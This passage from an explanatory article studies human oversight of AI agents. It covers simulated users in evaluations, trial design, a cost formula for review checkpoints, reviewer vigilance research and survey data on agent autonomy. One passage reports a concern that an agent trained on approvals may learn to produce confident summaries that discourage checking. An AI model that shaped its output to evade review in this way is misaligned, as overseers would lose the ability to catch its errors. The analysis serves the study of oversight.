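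In software tasks, simulated users may know too much about the work. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that one simulated user put code in its messages 3.46 times as often as real users did. In one case, the real user said only that a program was not updating properly, but the simulated user identified the bug and explained how to fix it. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) notes that its simulated user reads every action the agent takes and its result, while a developer may only skim them.

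Stand-ins can be stricter than people in some ways and more lenient in others. Kim and colleagues compared five stand-in designs with 89 recorded coding sessions. In 45 to 70 percent of replays, the stand-in requested work that the real developer had never wanted. One design also let the agent continue at a point where the real developer had intervened in 96 percent of its replays. In another test, a stand-in called a package of branding materials "perfect" although the agent had not made the logo or banner. Researchers therefore can't correct for stand-ins by subtracting a few points from the supervised score.

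Checking that a simulated user's messages look natural does little to show how well it would supervise. A good reply to an agent's question is not evidence that a supervisor would notice a mistake nobody had mentioned. This limits what can be concluded from two findings: reviewers of *Collaborative Gym* conversations could not reliably tell simulated users from real ones, and *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports that only four of 312 simulated replies were wrong.

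The choice of stand-in for the human can also change the result. Seshadri and colleagues tested the same agent with different models playing the customer, and its success rate moved from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), replacing a neutral user with a fussy expert lowered one agent's success rate by 6.7 points. A five-point difference between supervised and unattended agents would mean little if it came from a single stand-in.

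Stand-ins for people are still useful for narrowing down many possible configurations. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend that people then repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, and that researchers report whether the ranking stays the same.

### A fair comparison

The online shop could avoid most of these errors by comparing five ways of handling refunds in an adapted version of the ideal test described at the start.

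| Group | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Employee without AI | What people can do alone |
| Unattended agent | What the AI can do alone |
| Unattended agent with extra computing for checks | Whether more computing can replace a reviewer |
| Employee approves every refund | The effect of full review |
| Employee approves refunds above $500 | The effect of selective review |

The agents would all have the same model, tools and customer information, and the third group would get as much extra computing as the reviewed agents use. The shop would randomly assign trained employees to the three groups that need them and keep them there, since habits from one arrangement may carry over to another. It would distribute incoming requests at random, balancing the groups by request type and difficulty as recorded on arrival. Each request would count toward its original group even if the agent escalated it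 or the customer gave up.

To limit the harm, the two unattended agents could work on a copy of the payment system while staff outside the study settled the real refunds. The study could then measure the agents' decisions safely, but not how customers would have reacted to them.

Auditors who did not know which group had handled a request would judge whether the decision was right. The shop would also record refunds settled per day, all staff time, including time spent on repairs, and both the total loss and the largest single loss. Auditing every case would be expensive. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having a model rate all the cases and people rate a sample. People would rate more cases where the model predicts their ratings poorly. Their ratings can then be used to correct the model's errors.

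The trial should last for months, because reviewers may become less careful and lose skill over time. Employees could decide a set of cases without AI at the beginning and end of the trial. The shop should recheck each refund after 90 days, since some mistakes are discovered only when a customer complains or the accounts fail to balance. If the shop has to change models during the trial, it should change them in every agent group on the same day and report the two periods separately.

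Rare failures determine how large the trial must be. If *p* and *q* are the failure rates in two groups, the number of requests each group needs is roughly

*n* = 7.85(*p* + *q*)/(*p* − *q*)².

If the unattended agent makes a serious error once in 1,000 requests and review halves that rate, each group needs about 47,000 requests to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A trial that splits 1,000 requests a day among five groups would take nearly eight months. If some reviewers miss two or three times as many errors as others, the reviewed groups would have to be larger.

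A smaller trial could estimate the same effect in two parts. The shop would count serious errors by the unattended agent, then plant harmless test errors among the requests that employees review. Planting one error per 100 requests would give 100 test errors in 10,000 requests, enough to estimate the detection rate to within about ten percentage points. If employees caught half, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would fall to about one in 2,000. The planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as real ones. The shop could check this by comparing them with the mistakes its auditors find.

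## Whether checkpoints lose value as agents become more reliable

With a trial like the one just described, the shop could measure how often its agent makes mistakes and how many of them employees catch. If the agent keeps improving, employees will spend the same hours on review and find fewer mistakes. Whether the shop should then stop reviewing depends on both how often mistakes occur and how much each one costs.

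### The break-even error rate

Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent gets wrong and *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch. An uncaught error costs *L*, and repairing a caught one costs *r*. Each review costs *c*. Reviewers also wrongly change a share *f* of good results, and each such change costs *h*.

Without a checkpoint, errors cost *pL* per task on average. With one, the shop pays *c* for the review, *pdr* for repairs, *p*(1 − *d*)*L* for the errors reviewers miss and (1 − *p*)*fh* for the good work they spoil. The checkpoint pays if the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

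*p* · *d* · (*L* − *r*) > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *h*.

The left side is what review saves and the right side is what it costs. The two are equal when the error rate is

*p* = (*c* + *fh*) / (*d*(*L* − *r*) + *fh*).

Suppose a missed error costs $1,000, a repair $50 and a review $5, and reviewers wrongly change 2 percent of good results, which costs $20 each time. The table shows the lowest error rate at which review saves money, both with these figures and with the cost of a missed error raised to $100,000. The lowest detection rate, 13.6 percent, comes from the testers who saw a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment.

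| Detection rate | Break-even if a missed error costs $1,000 | Break-even if it costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.57% | 0.005% |
| 60% | 0.95% | 0.009% |
| 13.6% | 4.2% | 0.04% |

If the agent gets 5 percent of tasks wrong, even the inattentive reviewers save more than they cost, $6.46 per task against $5.38. At a 1 percent error rate, they save only $1.29 and cost $5.40, while reviewers who catch 60 percent of errors still just about break even. Below a 0.57 percent error rate, even a perfect reviewer would cost more than the errors.

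If the shop trusts this better agent with tasks on which a mistake costs $100,000, review becomes worthwhile again. The error rate is still 1 percent, and the inattentive reviewers still miss most errors, but they save about $136 per task, which puts review ahead by a wide margin.

The calculation treats the error rate, the detection rate and the loss as independent, but making an agent more reliable may also change the detection rate and the loss.

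### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where some important targets are rare. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer in North America find three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In the experiment that started this line of research, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of trials with a target from 50 percent to 1 percent. People then missed 30 percent of targets, up from 7 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

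In the shop example, that would lower the detection rate from 93 to 70 percent and raise the break-even error rate from 0.61 to 0.81 percent. The loss is real but much smaller than the difference between an attentive reviewer and one who approves nearly everything.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They looked separately at *sensitivity*, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, and the *criterion*, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity but made people much more reluctant to report a target. An airport screener who sees a blurred, knife-like shape might open the bag if knives turn up every few minutes, but let it through if they turn up every few months.

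Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. The true effect may be smaller than the reported average, since the smallest studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Few of the studies tested targets rarer than 1 percent, which is how rare a very reliable agent's errors would be.

The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, but refund reviewers seldom get that feedback. Caruso and colleagues note that in some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and count more things as targets when real ones become scarce. A reviewer who finds no bad refunds for a week might therefore start rejecting ones that are merely unusual. This would raise *f* in the formula instead of lowering *d*, and either change makes review less valuable.

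Inattention may be another cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering.

None of this research involved checking an AI agent's work. Reading a contract or a code change takes more reasoning than spotting a shape, and an obvious mistake will stand out however rare it is. But the basic difficulty is the same, because a person has to keep looking for something they have learned from experience is probably absent.

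### Remedies for rare errors

Many obvious remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at. The evidence for using two reviewers is mixed. If each independently misses 40 percent of errors, together they miss 16 percent. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who see the same low rate of targets can start making the same mistakes, which would make the second reviewer less useful.

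Planting known targets works better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 percent of the displays. When the researchers planted 50 extra displays, half or all of which contained a T, and told students after each one whether they were right, the students found more of the other Ts and still raised very few false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, planting one kind mainly helped people find that kind. A shop that plants duplicate refunds may therefore help its staff notice duplicates but not forged receipts.

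Planting one error for every 20 real tasks would add 25 cents of review time per task. With a 1 percent error rate and a $1,000 loss from each missed error, this pays for itself if it raises the detection rate by about three percentage points, not counting the work of inventing the errors. But planting errors is not always the best use of review time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

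If planted errors make reviewers more alert, a team that uses them to estimate its detection rate and then stops planting them will overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch afterward.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people check a better AI less carefully. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and pick out the candidates with strong mathematical skills. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's skills, so each had a right answer. Recruiters earned a bonus for accuracy.

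Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI systems, and told those with AI how accurate their system was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications, with feedback, before the 32 that counted. In the table, the figure for each AI group is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of that group's system.

| AI's accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
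|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75 percent AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But they did not spend clearly less time than recruiters with no AI. The worse AI may therefore have given its users a reason to check, rather than the better AI making its users lazy.

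The experiment is best known for a different result, that recruiters with the worse AI made better decisions. The accuracy gap was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance, so HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* overstates the results in calling them "clear and striking". The gap came close to statistical significance only on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy gap would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time and effort. Collins also points out that the instructions used warmer praise for the better AI, so the wording may have influenced recruiters as much as the numbers.

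Dell'Acqua's explanation is that checking takes effort, so a sensible person checks only when the AI is likely enough to be wrong. Suppose a reviewer dislikes checking a case about as much as a 20 percent chance of getting it wrong. With an AI that errs on 25 percent of cases, this reviewer checks everything and, if checking always works, makes no mistakes. With an AI that errs on 15 percent, the reviewer checks nothing and 15 percent of the decisions are wrong, so the better AI leads to a worse combined result. Errors fall back toward zero only as the AI approaches perfection.

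The reviewer in this example is acting reasonably, given how a mistake would affect them. The employer may lose far more from the same mistake, and would have to change the reviewer's incentives to get them to check more.

More effort would not necessarily have justified keeping these recruiters. Collins notes that recruiters who overruled the 85 percent accurate AI lowered its accuracy by more than ten points. The recruiters with the 75 percent accurate AI worked harder, but they were only about as accurate as the AI would have been alone.

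### Larger tasks and larger losses

People tend to hand over more to an agent as it improves, so losses can grow even though they would shrink if its tasks stayed the same. The shop might first let its agent issue single refunds, then let it rewrite the refund policy for every customer. If the error rate falls from 5 to 0.5 percent while the cost of an error rises from $1,000 to $100,000, the expected loss per task rises from $50 to $500.

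Longer tasks also have more places to go wrong. If each step has a chance *e* of spoiling the result, a task of *n* steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. An agent that errs on one step in 1,000 will fail about 1 percent of ten-step tasks. A later agent that is five times as reliable, erring on one step in 5,000, will fail about 9.5 percent of 500-step tasks. Agents often correct their own mistakes, so these figures overstate the danger, but they show why reliability per step can improve without making the results safer to accept unread.

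Some evidence suggests that people are giving agents longer tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code works before it stops or the user interrupts it. The cutoff for the longest 0.1 percent of turns rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, though the typical turn still took about 45 seconds. Wider permissions can matter more than longer turns, because an agent with access to a live database can delete it in a moment.

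Agents with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76 percent reliability required people to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. A likely reason is that doubtful results are easier to identify in some systems than in others.

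### What users and companies do

Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026 show that experienced Claude Code users approved individual actions less often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times.

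Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible because someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder work that needs more guidance. People who reach 750 sessions also probably trusted the tool more than average from the start.

More interruptions don't necessarily mean people catch more errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about a third supplied missing technical information or corrections. Others happened because Claude was slow or the user had enough help to continue alone. The figures don't include a detection rate, so they can't show whether these users were safer than people who approved every step.

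Claude also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions act as checkpoints that don't depend on a person staying alert, but they work only when the agent realises it is unsure. They don't catch the more worrying mistakes, which are the ones the agent makes confidently.

By contrast, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two company surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat, the second of which found more support for human approval. In July 2026, 75 percent of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said they already allowed some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were building toward it within a year. In August, 56 percent said so. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42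 percent.

That rise was statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the surveys are weak evidence that companies changed course, because VentureBeat did not ask the same people twice, and each survey drew on readers and panel members who chose to answer. In the August survey, 53 percent of respondents had the final say on AI purchases, compared with 44 percent in the earlier one. Among those people, the share fell from 88 to 61 percent, so their greater presence in August does not explain the drop, though differences in industry or company size still could.

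The question also combined practice with plans. In August, 32 percent of organisations with agents already allowed such changes, and another 24 percent were working toward them. A company can drop a plan within a month much more easily than it can rebuild its release process. The August figure also depends on which organisations are counted, and is 47 percent when those without autonomous agents are included. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (late July 2026) put the share at two-thirds of 157 organisations. If that figure comes from an earlier survey, the share rose before it fell, but the figure may simply include organisations without agents.

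Companies had reason to be cautious. Of the August respondents whose organisations test their AI before release, 61 percent said that at least one system had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers during the previous year. Larger surveys suggest that agents and limits on them are both becoming more common. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 technology workers in which agent use had risen sharply over the year, while most organisations still restricted what agents could do alone. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers described in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), over half said their AI could act by itself, and 87 percent saw gaps in how they approve and control it.

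### Chess teams

Chess is an older case in which the human contribution shrank. After losing a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997 while world champion, Garry Kasparov promoted games in which each player could consult a computer. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their skill in directing the programs. At the time, programs calculated better than people but still misjudged some long-term plans, and a person could choose when two programs recommended different moves.

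Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human player. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think, top-level games now nearly always end in draws. People still choose openings and decide which positions the program should study longest, but a person who overrules the program's move is more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. In the formula, *d* has become very small while *f* has not.

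Chess is an unusually favourable case for removing people, though. The rules never change, winning is precisely defined, and a mistake loses only one game however strong the program becomes. With a refund agent, what the customer or employer wants may be unclear, and mistakes do more harm as the agent is given more permissions.

### Should checkpoints fade, move or change?

Collins argues for removing people from simple prediction tasks such as the one the recruiters did. Mitchell and colleagues describe and reject a broader version of this view, that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. Collins's narrower argument fits the formula and the evidence when the tasks are alike, each error does little harm and the AI is better than its reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled experiments showed the same pattern, and Waymo's low crash rates show that a system can do well without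 a human driver.

The broader claim about checkpoints goes well beyond that evidence. OpenAI's research agents, whose success rate doubled in seven months, still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they received in October. Many kinds of work are therefore far from the break-even point. A lower error rate would not be enough to reach it if the loss from each error grew faster than the error rate fell.

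A company that stops routine review can still track its error rate cheaply by checking a random sample. Reviewing one task in 50 costs ten cents per task at the earlier prices. With 1,000 tasks a day and a 1 percent error rate, a careful auditor would find about one error a week, enough to notice within a month or two if errors became several times as common.

Anthropic thinks people should be able to intervene when it matters, but opposes rules that would require them to approve every action. The company sells the agent and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the arithmetic supports the general idea. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent error rate on 1,000 tasks. An error would cost $1,000 on 990 of them and $100,000 on the other ten. The other costs are the same as before.

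| Tasks reviewed | Detection rate | Cost of review | Losses avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 13.6% | $5,396 | $2,638 | −$2,758 |
| All 1,000 | 60% | $5,396 | $11,640 | $6,244 |
| The ten largest | 13.6% | $54 | $1,359 | $1,305 |
| The ten largest | 60% | $54 | $5,997 | $5,943 |

Careful review of all 1,000 tasks is slightly better than careful review of ten, but takes 100 times as much work. If reading everything makes the reviewers careless, they do much better reviewing only the ten. At a 60 percent detection rate, the shop could spend nearly $600 on reviewing each large task and still break even. That would pay for several hours of an expert's time.

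Reviewing only the largest tasks does not make errors more common among the tasks reviewed, so reviewers may still become too reluctant to report one. Choosing tasks that are also more likely to contain errors would help. Both methods require someone to recognise the dangerous tasks beforehand, and a change that looks routine can be dangerous.

Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person who approved only those would see about eight prompts in every 1,000 actions. But Claude classified the actions from limited context, and a reversible action can do a lot of damage before anyone reverses it. People also do not seem to be saving their attention for difficult decisions. Some human involvement was apparent in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent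 on complex ones, though complex tasks are not always risky.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that moving checkpoints is not enough, because using agents weakens the skills and attention that oversight requires. They add that if developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage checking. Their proposals include having reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, planting errors, rotating staff, doing some work without AI, and choosing reviewers who gain nothing from approval.

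Research on rare targets supports the concern that reviewers become less vigilant, and so does the recruiters' use of time. The evidence that agents do lasting damage to people's judgement is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts and on early brain measurements of people writing essays with AI, and they don't test their proposals in combination.

Some of the proposed warning signs could also mislead, such as reviewers spending less time while approving just as much. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the 75 percent AI cut their time per application from about 33 seconds in the first half to 28 in the second, with almost no change in how much they gained from the AI. They had probably become more efficient. Planting errors would be a better way to test whether reviewers are still checking carefully.

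The stakes again determine whether such measures are worth their cost. Asking reviewers to decide each case before seeing the agent's answer might double the cost of a review from $5 to $10. At a 1 percent error rate and a loss of $1,000 per error, a $10 review would not be worthwhile even if it made reviewers perfect, because catching every error would save only $9.50 per task. If each error cost $100,000, raising the detection rate by ten percentage points would save about $100 per task.
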